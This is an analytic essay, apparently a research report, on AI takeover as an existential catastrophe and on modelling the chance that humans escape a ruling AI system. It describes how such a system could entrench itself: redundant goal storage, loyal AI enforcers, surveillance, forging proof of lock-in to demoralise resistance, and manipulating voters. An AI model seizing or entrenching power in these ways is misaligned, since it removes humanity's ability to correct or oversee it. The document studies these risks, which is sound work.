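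Whether an escape counts as a eucatastrophe depends on how likely it was. If humans had a 99% chance of escaping from a rule worth 5, the expected value beforehand would be 99.05, and escaping would add less than one point. Losing that chance would be a disaster, because it would lower the expected value by 94.05 points. If the chance were 50%, the expected value would be 52.5, and escaping would raise it by 47.5 points, as much as losing the chance would lower it. So work that makes escape more likely could equally well be described as reducing the risk of a catastrophe or as increasing the chance of a eucatastrophe. Greaves adds that we usually think of events as things that happen, and never escaping isn't something that happens on a particular day. Humans could fail to escape for as long as humanity lasts without a second catastrophe occurring at any particular moment.

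One could also define existential catastrophe by an event's actual effect on the value of the future rather than its expected effect, which Greaves considers reasonable. Under this definition, the takeover in her narrow-hatch case has a 99% probability of being an existential catastrophe, but it wasn't one if humans escape. Someone can consistently say that an event is almost certainly a catastrophe and later find out that it was not, which answers Cotton-Barratt and Ord's complaint about Example B.

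The drawback of this approach is that harmless acts can turn out to be catastrophes. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. This slightly changes when people meet and have children, and a century later a dictator is born who would otherwise never have existed and who takes over the world permanently. Helping the stranger then destroyed most of the value of the future. Greaves finds it a little odd to call the act an existential catastrophe, but she doesn't think anything bad follows if we do, since nobody could have known, and refusing to help might just as easily have had the same result. The two approaches support the same decisions in advance. Whether the takeover is a catastrophe or only very probably one, it reduces the expected value from 100 to 5.95, and that loss is what is worth trying to prevent.

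### Whose probability counts

A ruling system, its subjects and an outside observer could each estimate the chance of escape differently. Bostrom uses "probability" to mean how confident an ideally reasonable observer should be, given the evidence currently available. His example is an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they mean objective probabilities, which are chances that exist in the world whatever anyone knows.

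The value of a future can differ greatly depending on whether it is based on people's evidence about their chance of escape or on the objective chance. In Greaves's case Secret lock-in, people hope to overthrow a dictatorship that AI has secretly made unbreakable. Suppose their evidence gives the resistance an 80% chance of winning and restoring everything, which would be worth 100, while life under the dictatorship is worth 5. Their future is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 5 = 81 based on their evidence, but only 5 based on the objective chance of escape, which is zero.

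Greaves calls the first kind of probability *evidential*. It measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so it varies from person to person and changes as people learn more. This makes it awkward to define a catastrophe as an event that lowers the expected value. When the dictatorship becomes unbreakable, the subjects' evidence doesn't change, so the expected value doesn't fall. It drops sharply years later, when they discover the truth, so the discovery would count as the catastrophe. Human extinction wouldn't count as one at all, because nobody would be left to revise their estimate.

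So we need to compare the value of the future with and without the event, rather than before and after somebody hears about it. There are two ways to do this. *Conditioning* means supposing that we learn the event has happened and adjusting all our other beliefs to fit. *Imaging* means, roughly, supposing that the event happens and adjusting only our beliefs about what it would cause.

If you learn that a barometer's needle has dropped, you should expect a storm, but not if you only imagine pushing the needle down with your finger, because the needle doesn't cause the weather. Philosophers draw the same distinction in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which choosing one option is good evidence that you will be rich but does nothing to make you rich.

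We can apply this to the day when the subjects of the dictatorship discover compelling evidence of the lock-in. If we condition on the discovery, the probability that they are locked in rises from 20% to, say, 99%, and the expected value of their future falls from 81 to 5.95. That is a loss of 93%, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. If we use imaging, the probability stays at 20% and the expected value at 81, because the discovery doesn't cause the lock-in, so the discovery is terrible news but not itself a catastrophe.

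Imaging leaves the probability of lock-in at 20%, so in most of the imagined worlds where people find the evidence, the evidence is misleading. This is odd, but it is the right result if we want to know what the discovery causes rather than what it reveals. Imaging also helps with a case that Greaves doesn't discuss, in which the dictatorship isn't locked in but forges proof that it is, and the resistance gives up. This false discovery does cause a loss. If everyone would stop resisting once they saw the proof, then under imaging the expected value falls from 81 to 5. A ruling AI system that wanted to stay in power could have reason to forge such proof.

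The size of the loss depends on how we describe the takeover. If the event is just "a dictatorship takes over", the loss on the subjects' evidence is only 19% of a future worth 100. If the description adds that the dictatorship is in fact locked in, the loss is 95%. Greaves wants to count the locked-in takeover as a catastrophe even if nobody knows about the lock-in, and she can do so by making the lock-in part of the event we are evaluating.

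Evidential probability also creates a puzzle about past events. If a permanent lock-in happened in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, supposing that it happened doesn't change anyone's estimates today, so it seems not to have been a catastrophe. The obvious solution, which Greaves thinks may be enough, is to use the evidence people had just before it happened. She also points out that theories of scientific evidence face the same difficulty with facts that scientists already knew.

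With objective chances, most of these complications disappear. The chance of escape fell to zero when the dictatorship became unbreakable, and discovering this later doesn't lower it any further. But it is hard to say which chances are the objective ones. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the chance of whatever actually happens was always 100%, and no event ever changes the expected value. Greaves therefore looks to chances at a higher level of description, such as the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put between one in three and even. There are many such levels, though, and they can yield different chances. A political scientist might give a dictatorship some chance of collapsing each decade, because dictatorships often do, while an engineer who had examined its security systems might give it none. Greaves leans towards evidential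 probability for this reason, but she thinks one could reasonably choose either.

I think deciding what to do is easier than the theory suggests. People living under a ruling system, or trying to prevent one, can only act on the evidence they have.

### Very small chances of very large value

A more serious problem with the expected-value approach is that a tiny chance can outweigh everything else if the outcome is valuable enough. Bostrom estimates that if Earth can support a billion people at a time and stays habitable for another billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. If humanity's descendants settled space and most minds ran on computers, he puts the lower bound at around 10⁵² lives. On his reasoning, even a 1% chance that this second estimate is right gives the future an expected value of at least 10⁵⁰ lives.

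Suppose a ruling system confines humans to Earth but lets a billion people at a time live happily there for a billion years. There is a one in 10³⁰ chance that they will escape and settle space. That chance is worth 10⁵⁰ ÷ 10³⁰ = 10²⁰ lives, ten thousand times as much as all the happy lives on Earth. If the chance of escape disappeared, humanity would lose 99.99% of the remaining expected value, which would be an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition. Most people would find that hard to believe, because nobody on Earth would be any worse off and escape was already almost certain not to happen.

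Part of this is defensible. Bostrom and Ord do mean to include cases where a civilization loses the chance of something vastly better, even if everyone in it lives well, as existential catastrophes. Most of the future's value may well lie in unlikely outcomes, and an event that ruled them out would be a great loss even if daily life went on as before. But this is much easier to accept when the chance of those outcomes is 1% than when it is one in 10³⁰.

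Greaves notes that her definition does not depend on the expected-value formula. Anyone who prefers a different theory of how to decide under uncertainty can use its measure of value instead. One alternative is to ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, which would remove the one-in-10³⁰ hatch and keep the 1% one. But a cutoff can give different answers depending on how finely we describe the possibilities. A 1% chance of escape might consist of ten thousand separate routes, each with a probability of one in a million. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, we would ignore every route, and therefore the whole 1% chance.

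Another alternative is maximin, the principle of choosing the option with the best worst case. On this principle, a means of escape is worthless unless it is certain to work, because otherwise the worst case is still that humans never escape. Bostrom rejects maximin because we can never rule out imminent extinction, so if only the worst case mattered, we should enjoy the present and stop planning for the future.

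Changing the decision theory may also make less difference than one would hope. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that effects on the far future matter most, and claims that this follows from a much broader range of moral and decision-theoretic views than earlier arguments relied on. If so, a moderately small chance of regaining the far future will remain important on many of those views, though a chance of one in 10³⁰ may not.

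Even people who accept expected-value reasoning needn't care only about escape. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He doesn't regard it as absolute, since there are other moral ends. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule on the ground that, even if the far future matters most, many other ways of improving it have comparable expected value.

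Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the ruling system is worth 5, and the chance of escape is 1%. One project would raise the chance of escape to 10%, which adds 0.09 × 95 = 8.55 points. Another would raise the value of life under the system to 20, which adds 0.99 × 15 = 14.85 points. If a future under the system counts as a catastrophe at either value, maxipok favors the first project and expected value favors the second. The expected-value approach therefore doesn't have to put tiny chances of escape ahead of everything else, at least when the stakes are this size. It would do so if a free future were worth 10³⁴ times as much as a subordinate one, as in the example of the happy Earth.

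Probably no one could justify putting the chance of escape as low as one in 10³⁰, either. Bostrom points out that when scientists estimate a tiny probability for a disaster, the chance that their analysis contains a serious error may be much greater than their estimate. The same is true of good outcomes. Suppose researchers carefully study a ruling system and estimate that humans have a one-in-a-million chance of escaping. If there is a 2% chance that the study is badly wrong, and a 20% chance of escape if it is, then the overall chance is about 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4%, four thousand times higher than the researchers' estimate. Putting the chance near zero would require both a strong reason to think the system's rule would last and very little doubt about that reason.

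## Why rule by a superintelligent system might last, and what might end it

Every regime in history has eventually fallen or changed beyond recognition, so anyone who expects a superintelligent system to rule for millions of years has to explain why it would be different. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed explanation. The paper is about institutions that people would set up and run with AI, so its argument needs some adapting before it applies to an AI system that has taken power from people.

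### How past regimes ended

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes, which overlap and may not be the only ones. One is foreign intervention. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also weaken a regime just by being better off. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

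Rulers also age and die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. According to a version of the argument published by Econlib (2005), a totalitarian state needs reliable successors, but as long as freer rivals exist, it has to expose those successors to demoralizing outside influences or fall behind. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, presumably because most dictators lose power for other reasons first.

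New technologies and ways of living can also change people's values. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Regimes also fall to coups and revolutions. Soldiers and police sometimes join the rebels or stand aside, but rebels can also win when the regime's supporters fight for it.

### How AI could remove these causes

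Software doesn't age, and anyone can copy it exactly. Hardware errors occasionally turn a stored 0 into a 1, but a system can keep several copies of each bit, compare them regularly and restore whichever value most of them have. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip, which happens about three times in a million. With 21 copies, it happens about four times in 10²⁸. A system that stored a million billion bits in this way and checked them every year for a billion years would have about a one-in-3,000 chance of making any error. Modern error-correcting codes need much less storage to achieve this.

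The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a data center would destroy every copy inside it at once. The system would therefore have to keep copies far apart and replace any it lost. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could erase them all.

The goals preserved in this way could be complicated. Later generations have to guess what the drafters of a written constitution would have thought about new problems. An institution could instead store a whole mind that understood the institution's goals, and restart the original copy whenever a hard case came up. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to a supreme court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them directly.

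AI could also protect a regime from rebellion. Soldiers can bring down a regime by refusing to fight, but only if it needs them. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals did the fighting, policing and essential production, human refusal would make no difference. Rebels would have to defeat those systems, and Finnveden and colleagues expect loyal AI systems to far outnumber everyone else.

As an extreme case, they imagine an AI system watching every person around the clock. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. That comes to about $88,000 per person per year, so watching eight billion people would have cost several times the world's annual economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and AI could make the economy far richer. They also doubt that a dominant institution would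 need to watch people nearly that closely.

Technological change would also become less of a threat. A new weapon or industry can help a weaker group overtake a stronger one if they start out nearly level, but probably not if one side already controls most of the wealth and military power. Eventually there might be no important technologies left to invent. And a regime that governed the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects would have no richer countries to envy.

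MacAskill adds mechanisms that require less force. Rulers could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps eventually of human children, so that nobody wanted to rebel. People could also edit their own minds so that they never doubted a belief or wanted to reconsider it. Because people shaped in this way would refuse to take back control, a ruling system could offer it to them without risking its power.

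### What the argument claims

According to Finnveden and colleagues, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different goals, and to build institutions that would, with high probability, competently pursue those goals "for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument doesn't require superintelligence, but they assume that somebody with ample resources wants stability and has time to develop the technology. The institution must also have uncontested economic and military dominance, which it might get if most of the world's powers agreed to create it.

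The argument is that extreme stability is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution that its founders couldn't later change, and perhaps most people would end up with similar values after enough reflection. But if people were immortal and could easily give AI systems any goal they liked, the world's values might settle down by default, without great effort.

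They consider the arguments about preserving information and resisting disruption solid, but are less sure that anyone could give AI systems the right goals and keep those goals from changing. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because a civilization willing to give up growth and invention could avoid most causes of change. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

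They explicitly don't discuss whether such stability would be possible after an AI takeover. Much of the argument still applies, since a ruling system could copy itself, wouldn't age and wouldn't need human soldiers. But the institution they describe has founders who can spend years testing AI systems and choosing designs they understand. A system that took over because humans had failed to control its goals might not understand those goals well either, and it would face its own alignment problem each time it built a more capable successor. It could avoid the problem by making only exact copies of itself, but then it would stop improving. Its intelligence might help it find a better solution.

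### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A society could therefore pass the point of no return before anyone had the means to rule indefinitely.

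Whether the rule then lasts forever depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before. After ten periods, or 10,230 years, the chance that they are still in power is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. After 20 periods, or more than ten million years, it is about 12%. They last a very long time, but they will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. So escape velocity in the strict sense requires each period to be safer than the last as well as longer.

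MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, points out that good outcomes could build on themselves in the same way. A one-month pause in AI development might give people time to see that they needed another month. Jacob Watts, commenting on the essay, notes that the story about the government assumes its motives stay the same. Human leaders might lose interest in ruling, or quarrel about what to do with their power. A ruling AI system could use its first years to stabilize its goals as well as its position, if it knew how. If it succeeded, humans' best chance of escape would come early.

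### Why a gradual loss might not reverse

Kulveit and colleagues think a loss of control could be "effectively irreversible" even if no AI system ever seizes power, because humans would lose both their influence and their means of correcting the situation. Even brutal governments have needed people to staff their armies and police. Those people could refuse orders or, if treated badly enough, stage a coup, and everyone else could threaten to revolt. With AI in these roles, a government could do without human cooperation, and it might predict and stop unrest before it had any effect.

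Fixing one part of the problem could make another part worse. Suppose people lose their jobs and the government supports them by taxing AI companies. They would have an income again, but they would rely on a government that no longer needs them. Similarly, a government strong enough to protect its citizens from AI-generated propaganda would have great power over what they read.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes another obstacle, "irreversible entanglement", in which society can't separate its infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people who delegate more and more decisions lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions.

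These two obstacles would make regaining control slow and painful, but not impossible. People could accept years of poverty, or spend a generation relearning how to run a power grid, if nothing else stopped them. But an automated security force could stop them no matter how much they were willing to sacrifice. The case that disempowerment would be permanent is therefore much stronger if people have lost the ability to resist than if they have only become dependent on AI.

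In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it down. People who feel threatened by a technology often organize against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rural rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI, and skilled professionals may be better placed to organize than weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions. They could take different paths, and some could reverse course.

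This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control quietly, but a weaker reason to think they could regain it afterwards. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and they faced a government that still relied on human soldiers. Resistance is most likely to work while people still have something to withhold, and Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can currently intervene. On uneven adoption, they reply that a country that gives up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind, so the strongest economies could be the ones where people have the least say.

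### Overthrow by humans

To overthrow a ruling system, humans would have to want to, and they would need either leverage over it or enough independent strength to defeat it. All of this is possible soon after a takeover, when the system might still rely on human workers and most people would remember governing themselves. It becomes less likely as the system replaces those workers and new generations grow up under its rule.

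A society could look free and still have no chance of overthrowing its ruler. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would mainly need to stop its subjects from acquiring great military power and from settling space beyond its reach. It probably wouldn't need to restrict ideas or public criticism, because its AI supporters would stay loyal whatever the public believed.

Although the system would still make mistakes, a serious revolt would probably take many steps, each of which the system might notice, and it could learn from every failed attempt. Finnveden and colleagues see computer security as the main uncertainty here, since a highly centralized world might have weaknesses that a divided one wouldn't. They also argue that the collapse of past human regimes is not strong evidence that such a system would collapse, because AI could remove the usual causes.

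### Conflict among AI systems

The ruling system might be a group of AI systems whose members could turn against each other. The economist Robin Hanson, probably the strongest published critic of long lock-in, doubts that AI would lead to a single dominant power. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he writes that it is easy to imagine many immortal beings competing. His example is bacteria, which compete and which people thought, until recently, were individually immortal.

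Even copies of a single mind could come into conflict. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so two copies of the same person might each put their own happiness first. An AI system with goals like these couldn't rely on its copies to cooperate.

But a war between AI systems would free humans only if humans survived it and the winner didn't take over as ruler. The rivals might destroy each other's ability to govern while leaving some humans alive, or one of them might need human help badly enough to offer self-government in return. A long period of automation would make the second outcome less likely, because humans might no longer have anything useful to offer.

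AI systems might also be better than human governments at avoiding war. Two rivals could jointly build an AI to enforce a treaty, and each could inspect it to check that it would treat both sides as agreed. MacAskill adds that if territory is much easier to defend than to conquer, as he thinks star systems might be, rivals could hold their territory indefinitely. Humans would then live under several stable rulers instead of one.

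Hanson's doubts about a single dominant power are mainly a reason to think a ruling system is less likely to arise. They don't show that one would be short-lived if it did. If many AI systems competed without a ruler, the world might never stabilize, but humans could remain powerless throughout.

### Changes in the system's goals

Error correction can preserve stored data perfectly, but it can't stop a system from changing its goals as it learns. Human values seem to depend on habits, intuitions and beliefs, so new experiences can change them, and the same may be true of AI goals. Even a clearly stated goal can change if the concepts in it do. For example, if a system aimed to keep humans healthy and people began replacing parts of their brains with computers, the system would have to decide who still counted as human. Its answer could change what it did for everyone.

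Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent such drift. The institution could restart its original AI for important decisions, and give several copies the same evidence in different orders to see whether they agreed. It could regularly reset the AI systems that do everyday work, and use less experienced copies to supervise more experienced ones. If an argument kept changing its systems' values, it could keep them away from that argument, or stop doing philosophy altogether. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift.

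Hanson is not convinced. He says firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software is immortal too, but it "consistently rots". He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AI's values would be cleanly separated from the rest of its mind.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. Firms and nations change partly because new people join them and bring their own aims, whereas a ruling system could staff its institutions with copies of itself. Old programs often fail because the machines and other software around them have changed, and a world ruler could control much of that. But if it halted technological progress too early to keep that control, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. If it kept learning and expanding, it would have to keep preventing drift in conditions it had never encountered.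 So Hanson's objection is more serious for a ruling system that keeps developing than for one that stagnates.

Even if the system's goals did change, it would probably keep power, because power helps with almost any goal. Suppose there is a 1% chance per century that its goals change substantially, and a 2% chance that the new goals would lead it to give up control. The chance of escape through such drift is then only 1% × 2% = 0.02% per century. Drift could also make a kind ruler cruel, and it might eventually stop. Finnveden and colleagues note that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will sooner or later enter one. A drifting system could likewise arrive at goals that it then protected from further change.

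Drift would help humans more if careful moral reasoning led different minds to similar conclusions, because the system might then decide that it ought to free humans. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim would fail for institutions that kept doing philosophy if such institutions all ended up behaving alike. The claim would still hold for institutions that refused to do philosophy. Nobody knows whether moral reasoning would converge in this way, or whether convergence would favor human self-government.

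A ruling system could also become less competent while its goals stayed the same. Hanson warns in *Will World Government Rot?* that some kinds of systems decay over time, and that global governance might make the whole world system decay faster. A failing ruler might lose its hold on people, but it might also wreck the civilization that keeps them alive. Hanson later admitted in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had overlooked the most worrying case, a world government that is competent but has bad values. A superintelligent ruling system with bad goals would closely fit that description.

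### Release

The system might also give up power voluntarily. MacAskill writes that even a global dictator might later cede power or think hard about what to value. He considers such reflection less likely under a dictatorship, because a dictator can avoid opposing views and answers to nobody. A ruling system would be just as free from pressure. It would also give up more by returning power to humans than by treating them kindly, so even a kind system might keep power.

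Humans could regain control even if the system's goals never changed. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that resist all but a few approved kinds of change, such as those made by democratic vote. A system with the goal of governing until humans voted to replace it would protect that condition as carefully as its other goals, using the same techniques that could make oppression last.

People would have to get such a condition into the system's goals before it takes power, which would be difficult. If the system took over because people had failed to control its goals, those goals would probably not include a carefully designed way to end its rule. The wording would also matter, because a system could technically respect a vote while shaping what voters want.

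Ord describes lock-in as a state in which key features of civilization are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues instead ask whether the long-run outcome has become much more predictable. On their definition, human subordination is locked in if the ruling system will almost certainly never end it, even if the system could do so tomorrow.

### Outside events

A natural disaster could destroy a ruling system, but humans would have to survive it to benefit. Ord puts the chance that natural events cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century at about one in 10,000. If that risk stayed the same, the chance of such a disaster within a million years would be about 63%. These figures are for a civilization like ours, to which large asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions are dangerous mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need. Finnveden and colleagues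 point out that AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared, and that pandemics wouldn't affect them directly.

Most natural disasters would therefore be worse for humans than for the system ruling them. Humans would need an event that damaged computers much more than people and affected every site where the system kept copies. The system might also run out of a material that it needed and humans didn't. But it could foresee this and look for a substitute, and by the time it ran out, it might have used up much of what humans needed too.

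Alien civilizations are harder to dismiss as a threat to the system's rule, because they could already be stronger than the system when they first meet it. Hanson expects competition from aliens within roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". He may be right, but a billion years is still thousands of times longer than our species has existed. For Finnveden and colleagues, a lock-in of values counts if it lasts millions of years and greatly affects the value of the future. Aliens also wouldn't necessarily free humans. They might ignore them, kill them or rule them in turn.

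Even the possibility of meeting an outsider might not last. In about 150 billion years, according to one prediction, the expansion of space will leave each group of galaxies out of reach of all the others. A system that controlled its entire group by then would never meet an outsider.

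## From a yearly chance of escape to an expected loss

A ruling system might lose power to a rival or decide to give it up in any year, so humans usually have a new chance of escape each year. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of escaping within 1,000 years and a 99% chance within 5,000. But the future they could still have may shrink while they wait, so a late escape can be worth much less than an early one.

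The *escape rate*, *L*, is the chance per year that subordination ends, given that it has lasted so far. The *decay rate*, *D*, is the yearly rate at which the value still attainable after an escape shrinks. A simple model combines these rates with *q*, again the value of life under the system as a share of the value of freedom. The model is this report's own, though it resembles published work on how long civilizations and their achievements last.

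### A race between escape and decay

Suppose that *L* is 1 in 1,000, *D* is 1 in 10,000 and *q* is 0.1, and that humanity's future consists of many portions of equal value. A portion passes when the years in which people would have enjoyed it go by, or when the ruling system uses up the resources needed for it. Each year, one in 10,000 of the remaining portions passes. Humanity gets all of a portion's value if humans escape before it passes, and only a tenth if they don't.

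In any given year, humanity is ten times as likely to escape as a particular portion is to pass, so escape comes first for an average of ten portions out of eleven. Humanity loses nine tenths of the value of the remaining one, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 1/11, or about 8% of the future.

In general, a share *D*/(*D* + *L*) of the future passes before humans escape, and humanity loses 1 − *q* of the value of that share. The expected loss is

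(1 − *q*) × *D* / (*D* + *L*).

Calculus gives the same result. After *t* years of rule, a share *e*^(−*Dt*) of the future remains, where *e* is about 2.718. The chance that humans escape in a short interval *dt* around that time is *L* × *e*^(−*Lt*) × *dt*. Multiplying the two and summing over all *t* gives *L*/(*L* + *D*), the share of the future humanity can expect to keep in full. This takes the place of *p*, the one-off chance of escape, in the earlier formula (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). If outside extinction risk is the only cause of decay, *L*/(*L* + *D*) is the chance that humans escape before they die out.

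With *q* at 0.1 and *D* at 1 in 10,000, the loss is about 8% when the escape rate is 1 in 1,000, 45% when it equals the decay rate, and 89% when it is 1 in a million. The share lost depends on the ratio of the two rates, so even a very low escape rate can keep the loss small if the decay rate is much lower. For example, a 1 in a million chance of escape per year limits the loss to 0.9% if the decay rate is 1 in 100 million, whereas humanity loses 75% of its future with a 1% chance per year if that future shrinks by 5% a year.

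| Escape rate compared with decay rate | Loss if rule is worth 0.4 of freedom | Loss if rule is worth 0.1 | Loss if rule is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 5% | 8% | 18% |
| equal | 30% | 45% | 100% |
| a tenth as high | 55% | 82% | 182% |
| a hundredth as high | 59% | 89% | 198% |

In the last column, a year under the system is as bad as a free year is good. If the two rates are equal, the half of the future spent under the system cancels out the free half, so the takeover is as bad in expectation as immediate extinction.

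Doubling the escape rate helps most when it is close to the decay rate. With *q* at 0.1, doubling it reduces the loss from 45% to 30% if the two rates start out equal, but only from 89.1% to 88.2% if the escape rate starts at a hundredth of the decay rate. Halving the decay rate has the same effect as doubling the escape rate, so people who can't raise the escape rate could do as much good by slowing the decay.

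How much humanity loses in absolute terms can be hard to see from the percentages. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, so the future is worth four centuries at a 20% risk per century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

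By the same reasoning, a decay rate of 1 in 10,000 a year makes a free future worth about 10,000 years. With an escape rate of 1 in 1,000, the 8% loss comes to about 820 years of freedom. If the decay rate is instead 1 in a million, the share lost drops below 0.1%, but the loss in years rises slightly, to about 900. Humans spend roughly a thousand years under the system in both cases, but those years are a smaller share of a longer future.

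### How yearly chances accumulate

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes the risk in one period from the cumulative risk over many. If the risk per century is *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. He uses this distinction to criticize Bostrom's claim that even a 1 in 100 million reduction in existential risk would be worth a hundred million lives, if humanity could last another billion years on Earth. Humanity has even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long only if the risk per century stays below about two in a million. Many of the people he criticizes put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, so a seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk would require an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

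The same arithmetic makes it hard for a ruling system to stay in power for very long periods. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it has to keep the yearly chance of escape below about 7 in 10 million. Even a system with only a 1 in a million chance of failing each year will probably fall within a million years. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it has to keep the yearly chance below about 7 in 10 billion.

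The risk of extinction accumulates in the same way. If both rates are constant, humans will eventually either escape or die out, and a very long future doesn't by itself make escape more likely than extinction. Thorstad doesn't apply his models to catastrophes that people survive, partly because they complicate the calculations. The loss formula adds such a catastrophe in about the simplest way possible, with both rates constant.

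### If the escape rate falls

The blog post *the lindy effect* (2012) contrasts how long people, atoms and technologies can be expected to last. The older a person is, the fewer years they can expect to have left. An atom's expected remaining life is the same no matter how long it has existed. The longer a technology has been in use, the longer it can be expected to remain in use. The loss formula treats a ruling system like an atom, but a ruler that keeps consolidating its power would be more like a technology.

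In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) works out when anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilization, could last forever. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of lasting forever is zero, however small the risk. The chance is above zero only if the risks fall fast enough that their sum is finite. For a ruling system, the relevant risk is that humans escape, so they are certain to escape eventually unless the yearly escape rates have a finite sum, in which case they may never escape.

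Suppose the escape rate starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% a year. Eubanks converts a declining rate like this into "years at risk", the number of years at the starting rate that would give the same total chance of escape. Here the number is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. The chance of no escape in 20 years at 1% is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so humans have about an 18% chance of ever escaping. More than half of that chance falls in the first 13 years. If humans are still subordinate after 50 years, their chance of ever escaping is down to about 1.5%.

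With *q* at 0.1 and *D* at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.82, or about 74%. If the escape rate stayed at 1%, the loss would be less than 1%. Both cases start with the same escape rate, so an estimate of the current rate is of little use without some idea of how quickly it is falling.

If the escape rate falls more slowly, its sum over time can be infinite. *The lindy effect* gives the example of a rate of *c*/*t*, where *t* is the time elapsed and *c* is a constant. If *c* is 0.1, the escape rate is 10% a year after one year, 5% after two and 1% after ten. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, humans are certain to escape eventually. But a system that gets through its first year has a 25% chance of lasting a million years, and a 13% chance of lasting a billion. With the same *q* and *D* as before, the loss is about 38%. The loss is that low mostly because humans have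 an even chance of escaping within the first thousand years.

Eubanks also points out that no regime can last forever if it faces a constant risk, however small, such as a giant comet hitting the planet. Even so, this may hardly reduce the expected loss. Suppose we add a permanent 1 in a million chance of escape per year to the rate that shrinks by 5% a year. The chance that humans eventually escape rises from 18% to 100%, but the expected loss only falls from about 74% to 73%. Humans who missed the early opportunity would typically wait a million years, and by then almost nothing would be left to regain.

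Modest measures can make a risk fall fast enough. In another of Eubanks's examples, the owner of some data adds one hard drive each year and restores any that fail. If the drives fail independently, each with a 50% chance of failing in any year, the data still has a 29% chance of surviving forever.

### If nobody knows the escape rate

Suppose there is a 50% chance that escape is impossible and a 50% chance that the escape rate is 1% a year. The chance of eventual escape is then 50%, because escape is certain in the end only in the second case. A constant rate equal to the average, 0.5% a year, would instead make eventual escape certain.

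If 500 of 1,000 worlds of this kind have no chance of escape and the other 500 have a 1% chance each year, then after a century humans are still subordinate in all of the first 500 and in about 183 of the others. People who find themselves still subordinate should therefore put the probability of the hopeful case at 183 out of 683, or about 27%. Their estimate of the coming year's chance of escape has fallen from 0.5% to 0.27%, even though nothing about the system has changed. After 500 years, the probability of the hopeful case is below 1%.

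Tarsney (2023) makes the general point in a footnote to *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that if events happen at a fixed but unknown rate, every year without one is evidence that the rate is low, so our estimate of it falls with time.

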